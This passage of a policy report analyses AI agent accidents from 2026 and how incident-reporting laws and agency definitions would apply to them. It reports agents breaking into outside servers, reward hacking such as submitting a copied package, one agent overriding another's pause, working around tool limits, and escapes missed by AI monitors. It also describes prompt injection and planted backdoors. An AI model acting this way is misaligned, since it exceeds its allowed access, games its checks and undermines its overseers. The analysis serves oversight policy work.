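| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19 July | 20 or 21 July | 21 July |
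| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Gemini, three companies | May | late July | undated | 18 September |
| First visa application | May | undated | 8 October | 9 October |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | undated | 8 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | late September | 7 October | 9 October |

The next table gives the delays in days from the start of each event. Where the record gives only a month, the table shows a range covering every day in that month, and "late" means from the 21st onwards.

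| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 1–2 | 10–11 | 11 |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 | at least 29 | 83 | 97 |
| Gemini, three companies | 51–91 | unknown | unknown | 110–140 |
| First visa application | unknown | unknown | 130–160 | 131–161 |
| Other 19 visa applications | unknown | unknown | 38–68 | 39–69 |
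| Philadelphia tip | 65–74 | 7–16 | 81 | 83 |

Albanese counts 84 days for the Medicare portal because he dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised a two-month delay, but going by the dates, it was closer to twelve weeks.

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI far sooner than anyone else. It had also found the intruder itself and announced this publicly five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had noticed nothing, so they could find out only when OpenAI chose to tell them. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly required OpenAI to do so.

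The delays also have different causes. Hoefer distinguishes between when an event happens, when it is detected and when the victim is notified. In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before detection. If Anthropic had called the police within an hour of finding the tip, the police would have heard at most 16 days earlier. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the facts on file for at least 29 days, more than a third of the total delay, before it sent an email. A reporting deadline would have helped the Australians a good deal, but it would have done little for the Philadelphia police, who needed someone at Anthropic to read the logs in July.

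Counting these failures by publication date would also give the wrong trend. Nearly all the news came out between July and October, much of it because people were looking for such failures. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach because it was looking for more cases like Hugging Face. The first visa application and the Gemini intrusions date from May, so agents did not suddenly begin to misbehave in late summer.

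### Reward hacking, mostly out of sight

OpenAI names reward hacking as a primary driver of the Hugging Face break-in. The agent's score depended on producing the right answer, and an answer found on someone else's server would count as much as one the agent had worked out. In a smaller case found during the same investigation, OpenAI had assigned an agent to recreate a software package, and the agent obtained the original and submitted a copy. In its written reasoning, the agent had asked whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It received a high reward for the copy.

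This kind of cheating became more common during one training run, and the rewards reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the research model more likely to use similar methods in its hacking tests. A threat analyst would recognise the pattern, because human adversaries also repeat what has worked, but here the developer's own scoring system rewarded the behaviour.

Both of these cases come from OpenAI's training and testing. An equally clear case from an agent already working for users is hard to find. The closest comes from Anthropic's October report, which covers the company's internal use of Claude as well as its tests. In one group of cases, Claude got round limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This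 closely resembles reward hacking, because the agent completes the task but breaks a limit on how to do it, though persistence doesn't require a score to maximise. Use by a developer's own staff is also only a limited form of deployment.

Deployed agents may do this more often than the few clear cases suggest, because a successful reward hack looks like good work, as the unanswered complaints did in the earlier example. The agents at Hugging Face attracted attention because they damaged things along the way, and a less damaging cheat might have passed as a better test score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate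 the worst ones for the "motives" behind them. Threat analysts ask a similar question about intent, but METR would put it to the system's developer, who has the records to answer it.

### The outages of November

The evidence for cascading errors is weaker still. The obvious candidates are the outages that ran from 11 to 17 November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed first, for more than 450 million users, according to McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*. On Friday 13 November, air travel stopped across the United States and the personnel-systems company Workday went down. On Monday, Chase's banking services and the tools United Airlines uses to communicate with its pilots failed. The NSA's internal network crashed on Tuesday, and Apple had an outage too. Even the starting date is slightly uncertain, because McMillan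 dates the start of Microsoft's trouble to Thursday the 12th, while Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, date it to the 11th.

Many people suspected that an attack, AI, or both had caused the outages. The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hostile actors had caused them. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a failure during a server upgrade and said that AI wasn't the source.

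Officials did connect one of the seven outages, the NSA's crash, with AI. The Director of National Intelligence attributed it to hurried patching of flaws that AI tools had found. In such cases, engineers rush to fix a flaw before an attacker can use it, and the hasty fix breaks something else. The AI tool has worked correctly and the engineers have made the mistake, so the crash isn't an AI accident in the sense used here.

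A more general version of the argument is that AI now finds so many flaws that botched patches, and therefore outages, are becoming more frequent everywhere. This is plausible, but seven outages in a week can't settle it. Testing it would require comparing the number of patches, and the number of outages per patch, before and after the AI tools arrived. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told McMillan that old equipment was part of the trouble, and gave the aviation authority's systems as an example.

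The outages are better evidence about scale. If a foreign government had grounded the country's flights and cut off the email of 450 million people within two days, the next annual threat assessment would include it. The outages also show how hard it is to tell accidents from attacks while both are happening. The later version of the report by Grantham-Philips and colleagues adds a real cyberattack from the same month, on an unclassified CIA system.

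A cascade much more clearly linked to AI took place inside OpenAI. It began with the July outage of the company's software store. Later, faulty goals spread from one agent to another. One agent noted in its reasoning that Hugging Face was outside its assignment and that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists the agents' habit of adopting one another's goals as one of the incident's four causes. Each agent alone might have been fairly easy to contain.

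### Testing and ordinary use

All five cases began while a company was training or testing a model, not while a customer was using a product. Each case also involved a real party outside the training or test, such as Hugging Face, Services Australia or the Philadelphia police.

The tests were of two kinds. In the Hugging Face and Gemini cases, the testers had told the models to hack something. It is alarming that the hacking reached the wrong target, but few customers will ever give an agent that job. The other tests started with chores that people already give to agents: looking into medical spending, filling in a form and trying out web pages. The Medicare breach is probably the best guide in the table to what could go wrong in an ordinary office, because an agent with a research question ended up breaking into a government server. But that agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on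 its public models, which might have stopped it.

Few incident rates are available. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found a rate of a similar order in its own hacking tests, but the two counts partly cover the same events, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Dividing OpenAI's handful of known break-ins by the billions of runs it reviewed would give a minute rate, but OpenAI hadn't enabled internet access in many of its training environments, and its review could find only the kinds of incidents its search was designed to catch.

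None of these figures is a valid estimate of the failure rate of agents in use. Customers' agents have more safeguards and easier tasks, which should make serious failures rarer. But they also run in far greater numbers, with passwords and payment details that a test agent doesn't usually have. To find out which of these differences matters more, developers would have to search their customers' sessions as thoroughly as OpenAI searched its own runs after July.

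## Which reporting laws an AI accident can trigger

No US federal statute clearly requires an AI developer to report an accident, though the White House issued a reporting mandate in October 2026. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company whose model behaves alarmingly in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for that industry. Several narrower laws can still apply, but legislators wrote some of them for victims of hacking and others for catastrophes, so a moderately serious accident can easily fall outside both kinds.

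### The federal definition of an incident

Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines a cybersecurity incident for federal agencies. An occurrence qualifies if it actually or imminently endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority". It also qualifies if it breaks a law or a security policy, or imminently threatens to do so. The Department of Homeland Security repeats the definition in its contracting rules, *3004.470-2 Definitions*, where the second test also covers security procedures and acceptable use policies.

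Neither clause mentions an attacker or sets a minimum level of harm. An AI agent that breaks into a federal database does so without lawful authority, whatever its developer intended, so an accidental break-in fits the jeopardy clause about as well as a break-in by a spy.

The jeopardy clause is harder to apply to an AI agent that an agency has given access to its systems. Suppose an agency permits an agent to clean up a database and the agent deletes half the records. A lawyer could argue that the agent had authority to change the records but used it badly. But the deletion probably broke the agency's own data-handling rules, which would bring it under the policy clause.

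The victim of an incident has the duty to report it. Only federal civilian agencies must currently report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The definition sets no deadline, so agencies take theirs from other rules. If a stray AI agent broke into a State Department server, this law would require the department, but not the developer, to report it, and the department could report only what it had noticed.

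The visa applications are hard to classify under either clause. Anyone can fill in a visa form, so the model needed no special authority, and 20 bogus entries hardly endanger the system that stores them. The policy clause seems more likely to apply, because a false application may break the website's terms of use. But those terms may not count as an "acceptable use policy" under the statute, since that phrase usually refers to an organisation's rules for its own staff.

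Some federal staff have worked with a looser definition. 18F's *Security incidents*, a handbook page from a federal technology unit, leaves out "without lawful authority" and includes anything that "potentially" endangers a system. Under that definition, the deleted records would be an incident whether or not the deletion was permitted.

### The law for critical infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend the reporting duty to private companies in sectors such as energy and health care. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* puts the number of covered businesses at about 315,000. They will have to tell CISA about a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

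None of this is in force yet. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent a version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino found the review still pending on 10 November. The text isn't public, and *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes it's unclear how far CISA has changed its April 2024 proposal. The details below come from that proposal.

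CIRCIA keeps the jeopardy clause but drops the policy clause, so an incident in which an agent only breaks a rule doesn't count. The U.S. Code definition of a "cyber incident" for this law also excludes anything that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system, which leaves out all near-misses.

CISA proposed to require a report only if the incident has at least one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems;
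- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- disruption of its business or of its deliveries;
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company.

Under the proposal, an incident with one of these effects counts "regardless of cause", but CISA uses that phrase to cover different methods and routes of attack, and the incident must still have happened without lawful authority. Congress also ordered an exception for incidents that someone causes "in good faith" while carrying out a request from the system's owner or operator. CISA's examples are a contractor who misconfigures a device and causes an outage, and an authorised penetration test (a break-in that the owner has commissioned) that goes wrong. If a hospital installs an AI agent to maintain its computers and the agent shuts them down by mistake, the case closely resembles the contractor's.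 The hospital could lose its systems for a week without having to report it.

Under the proposal, CISA would tend to hear about the accidents that victims understand least. An organisation must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the incident happened without lawful authority, because CISA doesn't want to wait for proof. If it knows the cause for certain, it must report only if lawful authority was in fact missing. The hospital would therefore have to report its outage while it suspected a hacker, but not if it traced the fault to its own agent before the 72 hours ran out.

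AI companies might also try to use the good-faith exception for accidents in their hacking tests. In CISA's example, a service provider authorises a penetration test on its own systems, and the test accidentally disables software that its customers depend on. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report the outage. A company whose test agents escaped could argue that it, too, had authorised a test on its own machines. That argument seems weak for the break-in at Hugging Face, which had never agreed to any test. CISA also expects good-faith researchers to stop once they have demonstrated a weakness, and OpenAI's agents went much further.

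Like the federal definition, CIRCIA makes the victim responsible for reporting. A supplier doesn't have to report damage to its customers unless the law also covers the supplier and the incident has a substantial impact on the supplier itself. The developer of a stray AI agent would therefore normally have no duty to report what the agent did to somebody else.

Congress wanted these reports partly so that officials could study adversaries. The U.S. Code directs officials to identify the "tactics, techniques, and procedures" that adversaries use, and also to assess effects on public health and safety. CISA's new incident report form, introduced in November 2026, has a similar emphasis. Mascellino reports that it has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and that it describes activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for adversary behaviour. The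 victim of a stray AI agent could probably complete the form, because the agent's methods would be much the same as a hacker's. But the accident might then look like another attack in the data that CISA uses to identify trends.

### Crime, investors and personal data

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires no reports, but the policy clause covers violations of law, including hacking that breaks the act. Fischer and Presta explain that the act requires proof of intentional access to a computer without authorisation, or in excess of it. When an AI agent breaks in on its own initiative, it is not clear that any person intended the access. Gemini's testers intended a break-in, but their target was a company they had invented.

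Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cyber laws to argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct. This argument would be easier to make against OpenAI than Google, because some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face. But recklessness is a lower standard than intention, so a court would still have to accept that failing to contain an agent amounts to intentional access. If it didn't, an official would have to rely on a breach of security policy instead.

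Investor-disclosure and data-breach laws depend more on an incident's consequences than on anyone's motive. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Gemini's three break-ins caused no reported damage, so it seems unlikely that they were material to shareholders in Google's parent company. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached personal information in the Medicare portal, so a similar breach at an American company might not have triggered those laws either.

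### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires every "frontier developer" to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A frontier developer is one that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must also report but don't face that penalty.

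The legislature had accidents in mind. Its findings mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or removal of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
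- a model's use of deception against its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

None of these items strictly requires a human attacker. Even the item on weights could cover a model that copied itself out of the company, because the act doesn't specify who must do the copying.

The definition of catastrophic risk is much more demanding. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human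 did it.

Imagining a human in the model's place only partly avoids the question of what software intends. Murder and theft generally require a guilty state of mind, so somebody still has to decide what the imaginary human was thinking. The item on cyberattacks may avoid this problem, though the act doesn't define "cyberattack".

The act doesn't define loss of control either, and the definition matters because one injured person is enough to meet that trigger. If a court borrowed the broad definition in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, any injury from a model that exceeded its instructions could count. Under a narrower definition, a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose is still under control, and its developer would not have to report the error.

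The deception trigger is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed, so it's the closest the act comes to covering near-misses. But the model must have deceived its own developer. The agent in the British tests that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer wouldn't qualify on that ground, because the maintainer was an outsider. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory doesn't have to tell the state if a model secretly switches off its monitoring in a test designed to see whether it would.

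OpenAI's agents are a borderline case under the California standard. The company had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and the agents went on to take over a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. But an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone, and the standard also requires the behaviour to show that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the standard.

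### What reaches the state, and what may go further

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the act sets no deadline for developers to search their logs. Large developers must, however, publish a framework that covers how they identify incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The false murder tip supports this criticism, since under this law the 15 days wouldn't have started until Anthropic found the tip.

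Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to weaknesses, such as poor containment, that haven't caused a critical safety incident. Members of the public can report incidents too, through a portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Philadelphia police could have used it if they had known that an AI model had sent the tip.

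California's reports could eventually help federal threat analysts, but only if officials choose to share them. The office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the federal government, but must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety and security when they do. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must send the legislature and the governor anonymised totals every year. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. That first total could be zero, despite the accidents of 2026, if developers read the definition strictly.

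### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that the laws require frontier developers to report incidents to the state within 72 hours but define an incident in essentially the same way as California. Officials will therefore learn of incidents sooner, but only of the same few kinds. The 72-hour deadline wouldn't have applied in the case of OpenAI's late email to Services Australia, because nobody was injured, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

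### The European Union's serious incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track "serious incidents" and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. As Fischer and Presta summarise the definition, an incident is serious if it leads to death or injury, disrupts critical infrastructure, infringes fundamental rights or does serious harm to property. The definition doesn't require an attacker. It also sets no minimum for property damage, so a loss of a few million euros might count, whereas California requires more than $1 billion in damage.

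The Hugging Face break-in arguably did none of these things. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office without waiting to find out whether it counted as a serious incident. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

If the break-in wasn't a serious incident, OpenAI's report probably couldn't have breached this particular duty by containing too little. If it was, the Commission's guidance is probably a better guide to the law than the bare list of harms, and developers may also have to report the other intrusions of 2026. A cautious developer now has reason to report every break-in, but others may be discouraged from reporting because OpenAI was investigated after submitting a report that it perhaps didn't have to submit.

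### Four accidents under these laws

The table shows how the laws apply to four of the accidents. "Clear" means the law plainly applies, "arguable" means a competent lawyer could take either side, and "none" means there is no serious case for applying it. The CIRCIA row uses the 2024 proposal, and the row for New York and Illinois treats both laws as in force. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires no report, so the ratings for it cover whether there was a crime.

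| Law | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Gemini, three companies | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal incident definition | None | None | None | Arguable |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Arguable | None | Arguable | None |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| California, SB 53 | Arguable | None | None | None |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Arguable | None | None | None |
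| EU AI Act | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | None |

No accident is rated "clear" under any law. The federal definition applies to agencies' own reporting, and the victim was a federal agency only in the case of the visa applications. The Medicare portal was not American. If the agent had broken into a server of the American Medicare programme and taken non-public data, the entry would be "clear", and the agency running it would have had to report the break-in once it noticed.

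Under CIRCIA, the Hugging Face entry depends mainly on whether the final rule covers the company. The agents took full control of a server, which may well be a substantial loss of confidentiality. The Gemini entry depends on which companies the model entered and how badly it affected them. In the EU row, the three break-ins are arguable because of the Commission's guidance. The Medicare entry is weaker than the Hugging Face one because the victim was an Australian agency, and the AI Office might not regard the breach as its concern. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would get "none" in every row because the model didn't break into anything or hurt anybody.

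### Failing on harm without an attacker

The laws aimed at AI developers don't require an attacker, but most accidents still don't meet their harm requirements. In the hypothetical case of the hospital agents, one uncontained failure costs $100 million, a tenth of California's threshold for property damage. A dozen separate failures in a year would cost $1.2 billion, but the threshold applies to each incident separately, so none of them would count unless a patient was hurt and the developer had lost control of the model.

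A shared fault that caused about $10 billion of damage at once would easily pass the financial threshold, but the act's definition of catastrophic risk also requires that the agents evaded control or did something like a cyberattack. If they had all misread the same file while following their instructions, the developer could argue that the definition wasn't met. The developer could argue the same if a misread stock figure set off a chain of cancelled deliveries and 60 patients died. The legislature named malfunctions in its findings, but its definition leaves little room for the pure malfunctions that Stix and colleagues describe.

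Harm is also a poor measure of how badly control has failed, because it depends so much on luck. The false murder tip was marked as spam, which kept it harmless but didn't make the model's behaviour any better.

Harm thresholds apply to attacks too. CISA wouldn't require reports of blocked phishing emails, failed break-in attempts, or malicious activity that a firewall stops. But intelligence agencies and security companies watch hackers, so they can learn about failed attacks without a victim's report. The record of a harmless accident normally stays with the developer, so if a harm threshold exempts the accident from reporting, officials may have no other way to learn about it.

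### Whether the thresholds should be lower

One practical argument for high thresholds is that low ones would produce too many reports. Commenters on CIRCIA warned that a broad definition would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting", according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the 315,000 businesses in scope averaged one minor report each per month, CISA would receive almost 3.8 million reports a year. There are far fewer frontier developers, but each runs its models an enormous number of times. In Anthropic's hacking tests, about one run in 23,500 reached a real system. At that rate, a billion runs would produce more than 42,000 reports.

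Reports also cost money, and the people who can write them are often still trying to contain the damage. False alarms take up officials' time and can slow their response to a real emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI found several of the 2026 accidents by searching old records. If the reporting threshold were low, companies might search less carefully, because each discovery would bring a deadline and a possible fine.

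These are good reasons not to require a full report on every small departure from instructions. They are weaker reasons for California's thresholds, because the state could ask for a count of minor incidents instead. Large developers already send it regular summaries of their risk assessments, and adding a table of failures and near-misses, with the number of runs, would take little extra work. Threat analysts could use the table to calculate a failure rate, which would be more useful to them than a detailed report on one accident. Companies' incentive not to look for failures is harder to remove, but a legislature could reduce it by requiring regular searches or by protecting companies that report promptly from penalties for what they find.

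Federal agencies are also more tolerant of false alarms than the argument implies. In its proposal, CISA accepts that some suspected attacks will turn out to be something else, because it would rather have an early report than a certain one. It sees good policy reasons both for requiring actual harm and for including potential harm, but it chose actual harm because it read CIRCIA as requiring it. The department's model definition for cyber reporting is broader because it covers incidents that "could reasonably lead to" the listed effects while a company is still investigating. 18F goes further and tells its staff to "report early and report often". Messaging a colleague takes much less effort than making a legal filing, but 18F evidently thought that a missed warning would do more harm than an unnecessary one.

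How high the reporting threshold should be depends largely on what officials want the reports for. Officials sending help in an emergency can usually wait to hear about an event that hurt nobody, but those estimating how often AI systems escape control would lose most of their evidence if harmless events were left out. California's legislature wanted its reports to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond", but its definition of a critical safety incident suits responding much better than monitoring or assessing. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the act doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

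## How US agencies began to count failures with no attacker

In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with a short passage on AI failures. The administration wanted officials to plan so that, "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized". The passage covers accidents as well as attacks, because a system can fail without an attacker. Raunak and Cihon later quoted the passage in their slides.

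The plan was to add AI to the incident response procedures that government and companies already use. NIST would lead, working with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment, including the "fly-away kits" they take to a damaged site.

This was emergency planning, and an emergency team can restore a hospital's computers without knowing how many other hospitals had the same failure last year. But the team needs a definition of an AI failure, and officials need one too before they can count such failures.

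### The May workshop

NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). PACC-CCAP's *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management* reproduces the invitation, which describes AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk".

Raunak and Cihon's two categories follow the same division, separating attacks on an AI system from incidents the system itself causes through misuse or malfunction. Under malfunction they listed hallucinations, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task), sycophancy (flattery that can feed a user's delusions or encourage self-harm) and operational failures in settings such as critical infrastructure. Because the list includes reward hacking, an incident team might one day have to respond to a system with very high scores.

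Their working definition covers only incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "caused harm", and they suggested it could be limited further, for example to harms to national security and public safety. Anthropic's model filed its first stray visa application that same month. The application probably wouldn't have qualified, since the State Department never processed it.

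In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that finds technology for the US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. It separated intentional incidents, such as data poisoning and stolen models, from unintentional ones, such as unauthorised decisions and user error. An organisation close to the intelligence agencies therefore had a category for AI accidents five years before the 2026 threat assessment, which covered them in half a sentence.

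The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for the leading AI developers, had no category for failures without an attacker. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members exchange information on exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. An agent that oversteps its instructions might count as a flaw, but FMF's examples of flaws are jailbreaks and data poisoning, which both require an attacker. FMF also warned officials against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against rules under which companies could accidentally trigger a legal duty to report by sharing information informally.

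NIST announced IR 8621, its report on the workshop, on 2 November. By then "AI" had become "SI" in the title, and the scope had grown to include "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction. NIST plans to update its main guide to cybersecurity incident response, consider new resources for model developers, and clarify which responsibilities belong to developers, deployers and users. The plan to clarify responsibilities suggests that the workshop didn't settle how to divide them.

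### From harm to control

Events had made the report out of date before it was published. On 16 October, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten key practices. These cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

The agencies dropped the requirement that an incident cause harm. A control incident requires an agent to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company notices. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one. The false murder tip probably qualifies too, if a tip that ended up in spam is significant enough.

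The definition is also narrower than NIST's May category because it covers only agents and excludes all misuse. Excluding misuse makes the definition more useful to threat analysts, who could learn little about either stray agents or criminals' chatbots from a total that mixed the two.

Treating the AI system as the source of an incident also changes who has to report it. Under the cybersecurity laws, the victim reports what happened to its own systems. But the agencies wrote the key practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and those organisations have the logs.

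The weak point of the definition is the word "significant". The agencies list severity scores as future work and for now advise each developer to set its own. Suppose two developers each log 1,000 departures from instructions in a year. One treats any unauthorised contact with an outside system as significant and reports 60 incidents. The other counts only departures that cause damage and reports two. Officials who compared the totals would conclude that the stricter developer had 30 times as many failures, even though both developers' agents had behaved the same way.

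Near-misses raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hoefer argues for collecting them because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. But the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that is right, a large developer could be recording near-misses constantly and would need a rule for which ones to report.

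The agencies describe control incidents in different ways. The NSA press release (2026) defines them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". A company that relied on this sentence might not report an agent that escaped and then did nothing, which the joint definition covers. It might also report a prompt injection, which the joint definition excludes, because the user didn't intend that either. The joint document is the better guide, but a busy security team may well read only the press release.

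The ninth practice is to notify the government. Hoefer explains that the document creates channels for developers to share information on incidents and near-misses with NIST, NSA and CISA. It also calls on developers to keep tamper-evident logs, and to reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report before the agents resume work. Officials with a few hundred such reports could see which controls fail most often.

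The reports may still be incomplete. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, though companies have disclosed only a handful. He also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because people can't read so much data. Escapes that these systems overlook will be missing from any count. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend independent auditors.

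### Five borderline cases

The table shows how five awkward cases come out under the October definition and NIST's categories of May.

| Case | Control incident (October)? | Category in May |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No, unless the agent goes beyond the planted instruction | Attack |
| Planted backdoor | No | Attack |
| Reward hacking inside the permitted task | Arguable | Malfunction, if it does harm |
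| Harmful error by a system that isn't an agent | No | Malfunction |
| Fault passed between two companies' agents | Often no | Malfunction, if it does harm |

In a prompt injection attack, an agent booking a trip might open a web page where a thief has hidden an instruction to email him the company's customer list. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat its action as instructed, and the company has a cybersecurity incident. But if the agent can't open the list, it might find an administrator's password and use that to get in. The agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed from control incidents. The thief didn't ask the agent to use a stolen password, so one could fairly call that step a control incident within an attack.

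In a **planted backdoor**, a saboteur tampers with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it meets a certain phrase, then deletes files. The agencies treat this as instructed too, even if the tampering happened a year earlier. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a planted prompt leaves text in the agent's records, while a backdoor is hidden among the numbers that make up the model. An operator who found the files gone and no suspicious text would probably report a control incident. For a threat analyst, this is the most serious mistake of the five, because a foreign state's sabotage would be recorded as an accident.

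An agent can reward hack using only permitted actions. For example, the customer-service agent that closes complaints unanswered compromises a limit only if its task scope includes an unspoken rule about answering the customer first. A line might be drawn between two ways a coding agent can make a program pass its tests. Rewriting the tests interferes with the operator's way of checking the agent's work, so it is easy to argue that this is a control incident. Writing code that handles only the tested cases involves only permitted actions, so I would not count it. Reward hacking was therefore clearly included in NIST's list in May, but in October only some forms of it count.

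The agencies define an agent as a system that can take in information, interact with an environment and carry out actions by itself towards a goal. Hospital software that reads images and only produces a finding is not an agent, even if it misses tumours and patients are harmed. Connecting it to the hospital's calendar so that it could book operations might make it an agent, but a wrong answer doesn't break a limit, so a missed tumour still wouldn't be a control incident.

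Suppose a shop's AI purchasing agent misreads a figure and orders 10,000 oxygen valves instead of 1,000. The supplier's AI agent, which has instructions to fill the largest orders first, cancels a hospital's delivery to fill the shop's order. The hospital is left without valves, but neither company has a control incident, because the shop's agent made a mistake within its task and the supplier's agent followed its instructions.

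The answer changes if the shop's agent exceeded a spending limit, because the shop then has an incident to report. The supplier may have one too if the shop's agent asked the supplier's agent to skip a human approval and the supplier's agent agreed. The shop's agent isn't the supplier's operator, so if it isn't an "adversarial source" either, the supplier's agent acted uninstructed and the supplier has a control incident. The agencies' definition refers to "the operator" in the singular and doesn't settle whether another company's stray agent counts as an adversary.

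Excluding adversaries gives analysts a cleaner figure for how often agents stray on their own. But it also leaves out the pure malfunctions in the last two cases, which could do as much damage as an escaped agent.

### The White House's demand

On 9 October, a week before the key practices appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had demanded much more bluntly that AI developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The demand came after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa case prompted this first "action" by the task force. The White House issued the order within a day of the State Department hearing about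 the accident, which involved no attacker and no measurable damage.

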